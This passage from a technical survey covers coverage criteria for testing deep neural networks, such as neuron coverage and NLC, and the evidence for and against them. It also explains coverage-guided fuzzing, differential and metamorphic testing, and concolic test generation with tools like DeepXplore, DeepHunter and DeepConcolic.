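Surprise coverage compares test inputs with the training data. For each input, the tester records the outputs of a group of neurons and calculates a score for how unusual this pattern is compared with those from training. Some versions estimate how probable the pattern is, and others measure its distance from the training patterns. The tester chooses a maximum score, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that contain at least one test input, so high coverage requires a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With a maximum of 10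 and five buckets, inputs that score 1, 1.5 and 7 cover two buckets, or 40%. Raising the maximum to 100 puts all three inputs in the first bucket and lowers coverage to 20%.

### Does higher coverage mean a better test suite?

A coverage criterion cannot be used to distinguish good test suites from bad ones if almost any suite reaches 100%. According to Sun and colleagues, a few inputs from the training set can bring neuron coverage to 100%. Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images alone reached 100% neuron coverage on a ResNet classifier at a threshold of 0.2. A higher threshold means more inputs are needed to reach full coverage, but there is no agreed way to choose the threshold.

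Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption on a larger scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 classifiers on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods that make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. They retrained each classifier on the images from each attack, which gave 75 more models. For every model, they calculated several coverage criteria and compared them with two measures of robustness to adversarial changes. The CLEVER score estimates how far an image must change before the model classifies it differently, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input.

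The study measured correlation with Kendall's τ. For two measures, τ is the share of pairs of models that both rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. A value of −0.2 means that the two measures agree on 40% of pairs and disagree on 60%. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one, for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

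This comparison is weaker evidence about test suites than it seems, because every model was tested on the same standard test set. The differences in coverage therefore came from the models, and some networks may simply have neurons that activate more easily. A second analysis was more relevant because it measured changes after retraining. Models whose test sets had gained more coverage from the added adversarial examples did not gain more robustness. Both analyses concern adversarial changes, though, and a coverage criterion unrelated to them might still help find failures on images from a new camera or taken at dusk.

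In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared sets of tests. They altered training images in ways such as rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness, and kept those that the model got wrong. Some of these failures raised coverage when added to the training data and others did not. If coverage identifies valuable tests, retraining on the first group should give better models. On 11 measures of quality, most of them concerned with adversarial examples, the difference was never statistically significant (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This gives a developer no reason to prefer failures that activate new neurons, although it does not prove that the two groups are equally useful. Harel-Canada and colleagues had reported in 2020 that deliberately raising neuron coverage could make tests worse at finding faults.

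### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues blamed the existing criteria and set out eight requirements for a better one. Four concern the outputs of neurons. A criterion should describe their exact values, account for correlations between them, capture how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations (which graphics processors do quickly), need little work to update for each new input, and have no settings for the user to choose. They judged that none of 12 earlier criteria met all eight requirements.

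Their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, has no list of neurons or sections to tick off. It measures how widely a layer's outputs spread over the test suite, using the covariance of each pair of neurons. If $o_i$ is the output of neuron *i* and E stands for the average over the suite, then

$$\text{cov}_{ij} = \text{E}\big[(o_i - \text{E}[o_i])(o_j - \text{E}[o_j])\big]$$

Covariance is positive when two outputs tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons in it, $m_l$, and sums the results over all layers *l*:

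$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}_{ij}|$$

For example, a layer might have two neurons, and the test suite might have two inputs. The first neuron outputs 1 and then 3, and the second outputs 1 and then 5. Their variances are 1 and 4, and their covariance is 2. The covariance counts twice, once for each order of the two neurons, so the layer contributes (1 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

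To compare coverage criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test suites whose ranking they thought was obvious. One was the standard test set. They made the others by copying 100 test images many times with slight random noise. They argued that a good criterion should score the standard set highest because it is the most diverse. The table shows how much coverage each CIFAR-10 suite added to that of the training data for a ResNet classifier.

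| Test suite | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 2.15% | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52% | 0.05 |

Neuron coverage was highest for the largest suite, even though that suite contained only 100 distinct pictures. Most of the other criteria had the same weakness. NLC ranked the suites in the expected order for all three image classifiers tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

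NLC also gave higher scores to adversarial examples from two kinds of attack (2.4 and 22.9) than to the standard test set (1.0), while neuron coverage gave them lower scores. To check whether the criteria were responding to errors or only to the alterations, the team altered 1,000 test images in the same way without changing the network's answers. Some criteria scored these harmless images higher than the full set of 10,000 originals, but NLC did not.

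Finally, Yuan and colleagues used each criterion to guide a search for failures, keeping altered images that increased it. When NLC guided the search, the ResNet classifier got 8,716 of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images wrong, compared with 4,730 for random alteration. This comparison favours the guided search, which could make up to 50 attempts for each image it kept, while the random one always kept its first. But searches guided by the other criteria had the same limit of 50 attempts, and none found as many failures.

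### The case against NLC

In their reply, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (ICSE 2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lower the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5. Yet the larger suite cannot be less thorough, because it contains every test in the smaller one. In general, a new output lowers the variance if it lies within about one standard deviation of the mean.

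Yuan and colleagues had noticed this, and their method ignores any input that would lower the score, so the score depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 10 and −10 come first, the method ignores 5 and −5 and the score stays at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 after 10 and −10.

The effect was smaller in real networks. Kim and colleagues calculated NLC for three classifiers on 20 random orderings of the same test images. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size would not have changed the ranking of the suites in the table above, where the scores differ by a factor of two or more, but they could determine which of two suites of similar quality scores higher.

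NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Criteria with thresholds or sections avoid both problems because the number of items is fixed and an item stays covered once a test has reached it. They do this by discarding the exact values that NLC was designed to keep.

NLC adds up the absolute values of the covariances, which loses much of the information in them. In one layer of three neurons, the first might be correlated with the second and the second with the third. In another, only the first and third might be correlated, but twice as strongly. If the variances are the same, both layers have the same NLC. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. It would be 56 for one of their two example layers and 48 for the other. They admit that the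 determinant takes more computation and would not fix the other faults. It would also be zero for an entire layer if a single neuron never changed its output, which is a serious drawback in large networks.

The other objection is that NLC adds together the values from all layers. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so the total depends little on the rest of the network. Some researchers would accept this, since later layers represent more meaningful features, but Yuan and colleagues intended NLC to measure every layer.

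Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence for NLC, because it depends on assumptions about which suites ought to score highest. A suite that exposes more errors need not have higher coverage. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug runs less code than a broad suite that triggers none. Likewise, a set of adversarial examples may expose many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. Harmlessly altered images may not make a weak suite either, since the alterations push them closer to the point where the network's answer changes. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants, copies of a model with deliberate faults. The standard test set detected 44 of them, and a set of images altered without changing the original model's answers detected 46. The difference is small, but NLC's evaluation relied on the standard set being clearly better.

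Their evidence on diversity is less convincing. They compared the average pattern of neuron activity in the full test set with the average in a set of noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images. The two averages were very similar, about 200 times closer than when all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images. But averages can match even when one set contains 10,000 different pictures and the other contains only 100, and most people would call the first set more diverse.

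The critics accept that thresholds distort continuous outputs, and they call the eight requirements an appealing framework. They consider the guided-search experiment properly designed and agree that NLC could help steer such a search, although they object that its value can fall when tests are added. They think someone may yet find a continuous criterion without this flaw, but it might be hard to compute. Yuan and colleagues had already warned that coverage of a network is not simply analogous to coverage of code, and they never proposed a maximum value, so the dispute is partly about the word "coverage". The disagreement over evidence matters more to a tester, because NLC's advantage in judging test suites rests largely on rankings that its designers chose.

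### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this research used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead tested seven criteria on five language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The largest had 7 billion parameters, so the study does not cover models of the size now in common use. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, a measure of causal links between neurons, and two versions of NLC. One version of NLC counts every input, while the other ignores inputs that would lower the score. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text.

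Researchers first tested whether coverage responds to a model's errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Adding either set to the originals raised coverage under most of the criteria, but the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage on average than those that didn't. In models of the same type as Llama 2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the texts that caused errors and 21.6 points with the others.

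Many of these small differences were statistically significant, so most criteria respond to errors. But the response is too weak to be very useful, because a tester who sees coverage rise cannot tell whether the new texts caused errors or were just new. The version of NLC that counts every input fell whenever the team added erroneous texts, a behaviour that Kim and colleagues had criticised. On Llama 2, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on the attack.

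The criteria did better as measures of diversity. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison between a varied test suite and altered copies of a small part of it. The suites ranked in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model. This test uses the ranking that Kim and colleagues dispute. The results also differ sharply from those of Yuan and colleagues, who had found that NLC passed and most other criteria failed. On language models, boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage passed every time, while the two versions of NLC passed in only three of six cases. The results differ possibly because Yuan and colleagues counted only the coverage that a suite added beyond that of the training data, whereas Ren and colleagues measured the suite by itself.

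The team also tested how the balance of categories affects coverage by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. The first increase is less informative, because adding tests can never lower coverage under a criterion based on thresholds. The second is more informative because the two larger suites are the same size. Boundary coverage on Llama 2 rose from 31.3% to 32.7% when the number of texts doubled, and to 45.0% when half of them came from a second class. A suite with low coverage may therefore be missing whole categories of input.

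Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they altered texts. Random alterations produced wrong answers in 15.89% of cases. Using neuron coverage as a guide hardly changed this rate (16.04%), but combining neuron coverage with boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage raised it to 20.45%. The extra computation took about four and a half minutes for classification tasks and over two hours for translation and summarisation.

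The results on diversity suggest a more modest use for coverage. A developer who can label only some of the inputs from a new source could choose a set with high coverage, which would probably be more varied than a set chosen without considering coverage. The developer could then use the labels to count how many of those inputs the model gets wrong, which coverage does not measure.

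## Generating test inputs under coverage guidance

A coverage criterion can also guide the search for new test inputs. The search program alters a seed, checks whether the altered copy produces activity that no earlier test has produced, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The program still needs an oracle, because a new image has no label. The earliest tools either compared the outputs of several networks or applied a metamorphic relation to a single network.

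### DeepXplore and networks that check each other

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. If two networks label an image a car and a third labels it a face, at least one of them is wrong, so testers can detect the error without labeling the image. Software engineers call this differential testing and have long used it on compilers.

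The search starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class, *c*. The program picks one network, *j*, at random and tries to change the image so that *j* abandons class *c* while the others keep it. It also tries to activate a neuron, *n*, that no test has activated yet. One formula combines the two aims:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

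$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron *n*. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two aims. Suppose three networks give a red car probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for "car", the program has picked the third network, and the neuron's output is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.8. A change that lowers the third probability to 0.3 and raises the neuron's output to 2, without affecting the other two networks, doubles the objective to 1.6.

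The program finds such changes by gradient ascent. The gradient shows how much the objective would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The program changes the pixels by a small step in the direction of the gradient, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the networks disagree. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust a network's weights, which stay fixed here. The program then saves the image as a test, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. It stops when coverage reaches a chosen target.

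Unrestricted steps could turn a photograph into noise, so the program modifies the gradient before each step. The lighting constraint changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes the picture brighter or darker without changing its content. An occlusion constraint limits changes to one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. Another constraint adds tiny dark patches that imitate dirt. For networks that detect malicious Android apps, the program may add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, but may not remove any, so the app keeps working.

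Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five kinds of data. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left when shown a photograph of a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

The coverage term contributed little to these counts. The table compares searches on handwritten digits without the term (λ₂ = 0) and with it (λ₂ = 1).

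| Run | Disagreements found | Neuron coverage | Average change from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 without, 776 with | 69.4%, 70.6% | 237.9, 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 without, 680 with | 66.7%, 67.8% | 194.6, 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 without, 658 with | 68.9%, 70.2% | 170.8, 182.7 |

Pei and colleagues argue that the coverage term made the tests more diverse, and that a search without it tends to find many versions of the same error. But their measure of diversity, in the last column, adds up the pixel changes between each test and its seed. Two tests can both be far from the seed and still be nearly identical, so the figures show that the images changed more from their seeds but don't establish that the tests differed more from each other.

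Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build their networks independently. Networks trained on similar data may still share weaknesses, as the ResNet-50 copies described earlier did on pixelated photographs. The method also has trouble with nearly identical networks. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image in 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

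### DeepTest and steering angles

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, needed only one network at a time, because they used a metamorphic relation as the oracle. Their networks predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road, and a car should steer about the same in fog as in clear weather. *DeepRoad* (2018) applies metamorphic relations to the same task. Demanding exactly the same angle would raise many false alarms, since small differences in steering are safe. Tian and colleagues therefore tied the tolerance to the network's usual error:

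$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for photograph *i*, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered copy, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's average squared error on the original photographs. Angles are scaled so that 1 is the car's maximum of 25 degrees. For a network with an average squared error of 0.06, λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.3, which is an error of 0.55, or about 14 degrees.

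The number of failures depends heavily on this tolerance. For simple changes such as blur, brightness and small rotations, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 failures at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. They settled on λ = 5 and reported 6,339 failures in three networks that had placed highly in a self-driving contest. That total includes failures in artificial rain and fog, with one network in fog accounting for 4,112. Checking by hand, they judged 130 of the reported failures to be false alarms.

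A large rotation can change the correct steering angle, so for simple changes DeepTest counted failures only at settings that kept the network's average squared error within 0.03 of its usual value. This filter prevents false alarms but can also hide real failures. If a level of darkening confused the network on most photographs, its average error would rise and the filter would discard that setting.

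The program applies two random changes to an image, keeps the result if it activates new neurons, and then tries the successful changes again. In one test, 100 photographs covered 46% of a network's neurons, and this search raised coverage to 88% with 254 new images. Applying every change separately produced 7,000 images but raised coverage to only 75%.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is an older technique for finding bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer makes random changes to a program's inputs and keeps any input that runs new code, so that it can change that input again. Many small steps can then lead to behaviour that a single random change would almost never trigger. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the technique to neural networks. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe a similar tool called DeepHunter, which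 works as follows:

1. Choose an image from a queue, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Alter the image, for example by blurring it.
3. Run the network on the altered copy. If the label has changed, save the copy as a failure and return to step 1.
4. If the label is the same, check whether the copy adds coverage. Put it in the queue if it does and discard it if it doesn't.

TensorFuzz measures coverage by comparing activations rather than counting neurons. For each input, it takes a set of activations, often just those of the last layer or the one before, and finds the most similar set already recorded. If the distance between the two sets exceeds a chosen limit, the input counts as new. The tool generates inputs by making small random changes to existing ones, and the user decides what counts as a failure.

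Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors, in which a calculation has no valid result and the computer returns "not a number". They deliberately built a digit classifier with unsafe arithmetic, and none of the images in the dataset triggered an error. TensorFuzz found an error in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

TensorFuzz also compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 held-out test images, but TensorFuzz found disagreements close to about 70% of the images it tried, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on the network's input scale. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of attempts, so random noise of this kind would probably rarely cause a disagreement in use.

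DeepHunter uses changes that people would recognise, such as brightness, contrast, blur and rotation. It moves, scales, shears or rotates an image at most once, because repeating these changes often makes the image invalid. It also gives more weight to images it has altered less often. An image altered *g* times gets a weight of 1 − *g*/γ, where γ is a constant, down to a fixed minimum. TensorFuzz instead favours the images most recently added to the queue.

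Xie and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of fuzzing on a digit classifier, starting from 500 correctly labelled images.

| Coverage check | Choice of the next image | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Prefer less-altered images | 2,096 |
| Neuron coverage | All equally likely | 2,030 |
| Neuron coverage | TensorFuzz's rule | 680 |
| K-multisection coverage | Prefer less-altered images | 1,124 |
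| None | Random | 390 |

Coverage-guided testing found more errors than random testing in every case, but the rule for choosing the next image mattered at least as much as the coverage criterion. Neuron coverage, the coarser criterion, found almost twice as many errors as k-multisection coverage. Part of the advantage over random testing may come from the queue, since an image that stays in it can be changed again and end up further from the original.

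Fuzzers still use this loop. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, rebuilt it to process many inputs at once on a graphics processor and scaled each change to the range the test allows for that pixel or feature. Their version handled up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a one-at-a-time fuzzer and found up to four times as many failures in the same time.

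### Raising coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether deliberately raising coverage makes tests better. To two standard methods for making adversarial examples, they added a term that rewards a layer for spreading its activity evenly over its neurons, which tends to switch on inactive ones. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks.

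Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the test suites. Defect detection was the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Naturalness was how realistic the images looked, as measured by two automatic scores. Output impartiality was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

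| Property | Strong positive results | Negative results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Both strong positive correlations with defect detection came from the same digit classifier and attack, at activation thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that classifier and attack was −0.67. Most of the 64 correlations with defect detection were weak, so they are better evidence against a consistent benefit than evidence of harm.

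Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that their result is a correlation and does not establish causation. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight. However, a search with two aims will often do worse on each than a search with one, so this drop need not mean that active neurons make errors harder to find. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar effect. DeepHunter uses coverage only to decide which correctly labelled images stay in the queue, so coverage doesn't compete directly with the search for errors.

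### Comparing 84 fuzzing setups

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage criteria and three rules for choosing images on four datasets, a total of 84 setups. Each setup ran for 15,000 rounds with a fuzzer based on DeepHunter. The fuzzer's changes to the images included adding fog, rain and blur and altering brightness and contrast.

The fastest criterion, latent space class dispersion, measures how far the last layer's outputs lie from the average output for the image's class. A run with it took about two hours on average, compared with more than two days for k-multisection coverage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, k-multisection coverage took six and a half days.

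The slower criteria brought no clear benefit. Guiding the search with a criterion did not always give the highest coverage even on that criterion. On CIFAR-100, the failures found with k-multisection guidance reached 75.8% k-multisection coverage, while those found with class dispersion reached 79.8%.

The rule for choosing images made a larger difference. With TensorFuzz's rule, only 7% of the seeds led to a failure, because the fuzzer kept returning to descendants of the same few images. DeepHunter's rule raised this to 65%. A new rule that limits how often the fuzzer can alter the descendants of any one seed raised it to 78%.

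### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the inputs that cause failures to the training data to try to correct the errors. Pei and colleagues did this with 100 of DeepXplore's images, labeling each by the networks' majority vote. This raised accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images did.

Vekariya and colleagues worked with far more failures, about 1.5 million in total. They retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. The table gives the average accuracy on those test images.

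| Dataset | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% |
| Average | 2.8% | 80.4% |

Retraining raised accuracy on the images the fuzzer saved by an average of 77.5 points, and accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of only 0.37 points. But the starting accuracy of 2.8% was low because the fuzzer saved an image only when the original network got it wrong. A network trained the same way from a different random seed would probably get some of these images right without retraining on failures, so its score would be a better baseline.

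The test images also closely resembled the retraining images. Both came from applying the same set of changes to the same seeds. Only the coverage criterion differed, and it had little effect on the outcome. A traffic sign in artificial fog could appear in the retraining data and again, in slightly different fog, in the test. The gain therefore shows that the networks learned to handle these particular changes, often on pictures they had already seen in another version, but not that they would do better in real fog or with a new camera. The gains of language models trained on near-copies of benchmark questions, described earlier, were similarly narrow.

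The original test set was also not fully independent of the retraining data. The seeds were all the test images that the network had classified correctly, 7,400 of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and nearly all for traffic signs. The retraining data therefore included altered copies of many test images with their correct labels, which would help the network keep classifying the originals correctly. The true loss of accuracy from retraining may be higher than 0.37 points.

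The choice of seeds also affected how much accuracy fell after retraining. When the failures used for retraining came from seeds chosen by TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on the original test sets fell by 21 points on average, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a few seeds. Another possible reason is that fewer of the test images had copies in the retraining data.

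DeepTest's retraining experiment has the same weakness. Tian and colleagues added artificial fog and rain to driving photographs, retrained one network on 66% of the altered images, and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10, but the same image filter produced the fog in both the training and test images. It would be stricter to retrain a network on dark and blurred images, then test it on fog added to photographs that had never served as seeds. Testing on photographs taken in real fog would also show whether artificial fog is a good substitute.

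## Concolic testing of neural networks

A fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps the useful ones, so it may never activate a particular neuron. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that fuzzing produces plenty of data but cannot guarantee that the tests will meet a given objective. Concolic testing starts from the objective, such as activating a chosen neuron. The tester writes down the conditions an input must satisfy to activate that neuron and uses a solver to find such an input.

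### A program with two branches

"Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Concrete execution runs a program on actual values. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and records the conditions under which the program follows a particular path. Concolic testing alternates between the two, and software testers have used it on ordinary programs since about 2005.

Suppose a program reads two whole numbers, *a* and *b*. It checks whether *a* > 100 and, if so, whether *b* = 3*a* + 7. If both conditions hold, it crashes. The tester can start with any input, such as *a* = 5 and *b* = 8:

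1. The program runs on (5, 8) and the first check fails, so the condition for this path is *a* ≤ 100.
2. The tester reverses that condition and asks the solver for an input with *a* > 100. The solver returns (101, 8).
3. The program runs on (101, 8). The first check succeeds and the second fails, so the conditions are now *a* > 100 and *b* ≠ 3*a* + 7.
4. The tester keeps the first condition and reverses the second. The solver returns (101, 310), and the program crashes.

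Random numbers between one and a million would cause this crash less than once in a million attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer would soon get past the first check, but it would still have to guess *b*.

### Activation patterns

A ReLU neuron resembles a branch in a program, because each input switches it either on or off. An input's activation pattern, the list of neurons it switches on and off, corresponds to a path through the program. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) used this similarity in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* to build DeepConcolic, the first concolic tester for neural networks. A network with 300 hidden neurons has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many for any test suite to cover, so DeepConcolic takes its targets from a coverage criterion instead.

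Since the network is linear within one activation pattern, the tester can describe the pattern in a linear program, which asks for the smallest value of a linear quantity under linear conditions. For a neuron with weighted sum $u_i$ and output $v_i$, the conditions are

$$u_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j + b_i \qquad \text{on: } u_i \ge 0,\; v_i = u_i \qquad \text{off: } u_i < 0,\; v_i = 0$$

To activate a neuron, DeepConcolic starts from an input it has already run. It keeps that input's activation pattern in all earlier layers and reverses the condition for the chosen neuron. It ignores the other neurons in the same layer and all later layers, since they have no effect on the chosen one.

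Many inputs may satisfy these conditions, so the solver looks for the one nearest to the starting input, measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel. The program can do this by requiring every pixel's change to lie between −*d* and *d*, then making *d* as small as possible. Straight-line distance would not work because it involves squares.

### One step by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons in its first layer:

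$$u_1 = x_1 - x_2 \qquad u_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

For the seed (0.2, 0.6), $u_1$ is −0.4 and $u_2$ is −0.2, so both neurons are off. The first neuron switches on when $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by *d* and lowering $x_2$ by *d* narrows the gap of 0.4 by 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.2. The nearest input that switches on the first neuron is therefore (0.4, 0.4), at a distance of 0.2. There $u_1$ is exactly zero, which DeepConcolic counts as on. A tester who wants a positive output could require $u_1$ ≥ 0.01, and the nearest input would then be (0.405, 0.395).

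Deeper neurons are harder to switch on. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes $u_3 = v_1 + v_2 - 0.5$. While both first-layer neurons are off, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are zero and $u_3$ is −0.5 for every input, so the linear program has no solution. But if the search starts from (0.5, 0.5), where both first-layer neurons count as on, the solver can find an input such as (0.75, 0.5), which raises $u_3$ to zero. A failed search from one input therefore doesn't prove that a neuron can never switch on.

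### DeepConcolic's loop

According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic takes a trained network, a labelled test dataset and the training data. It then builds a test suite as follows:

1. **Rank.** Run the current tests through the network and find the test that comes closest to meeting a requirement that is still unmet, such as activating a particular neuron.
2. **Solve.** Starting from that test, compute a new input that meets the requirement.
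3. **Check validity.** Accept the new input if it lies within a set distance of some correctly labelled input. Otherwise try again, and give up on the requirement when the time allowed for it runs out.
4. **Repeat** until every requirement has either succeeded or failed.
5. **Apply the robustness oracle.** Compare the network's label for each new input with its label for the nearest labelled input. If the two differ, the new input is an adversarial example.

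The ranking adjusts for the typical size of the sums in each layer. A sum of −2 in a layer where sums go down to −100 therefore counts as closer to activation than a sum of −1 in a layer where they go down only to −10.

In the small network above, DeepConcolic would choose the second neuron first, because −0.2 is closer to zero than −0.4. The solver would move the seed a distance of 0.1, to (0.3, 0.7). If the next step started from there and activated the first neuron, it would reach (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.3 from the original seed. Because small steps can add up, the validity check measures each test's distance from labelled data, not from the previous test.

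Like the metamorphic relations described earlier, this oracle misses a wrong label that the network gives to both images.

### Coverage and adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, starting each tool from a single random image. On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage when it kept the largest pixel change small, and 95.9% when it kept the number of changed pixels small. DeepXplore reached between 80.8% and 82.7%, depending on the kind of change it was allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 85.0% and 98.6% respectively, and DeepXplore reached between 77.6% and 83.3%.

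DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. DeepXplore's designers had also run it on 2,000 seeds, so starting from only one seed put it at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that a solver can reach neurons that a gradient search from the same image misses, but not that the resulting tests are more useful, because a few ordinary images can bring neuron coverage close to 100%.

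The table gives a more informative measure, the share of tests that were adversarial examples, for three coverage criteria. Tests counted only if no pixel changed by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, or if no more than 100 pixels changed.

| Criterion | MNIST, change up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, change up to 0.3 | MNIST, up to 100 pixels | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
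| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not tested | not tested |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Under the 0.3 limit, neuron coverage produced by far the highest proportion of adversarial examples on MNIST, while boundary coverage did on CIFAR-10. Some adversarial examples differed from a labelled image by only one pixel, or by one step of brightness out of 255, but most tests met their coverage target without changing the network's answer.

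The share of adversarial examples also depends heavily on the networks and the set-up. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* used linear programs to generate tests for sign-sign coverage on ten small digit classifiers. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, compared with 0.02% in the table.

### Lipschitz testing

DeepConcolic can also test how sharply a network's output changes. For two inputs, the relevant ratio is

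$$\frac{\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert}{\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert}$$

where *f*(*x*) stands for the network's outputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds. Calculating it exactly is too hard for large networks, but a single pair with a ratio above *c* disproves a claim that the constant is *c*.

DeepConcolic looks for such a pair in a small region around an image. It first searches for an input whose outputs differ as much as possible from the image's. It then holds that input fixed and searches for a better partner, alternating between the two until the ratio stops rising. At each stage it tries steps in various directions, without using gradients, and keeps those that help.

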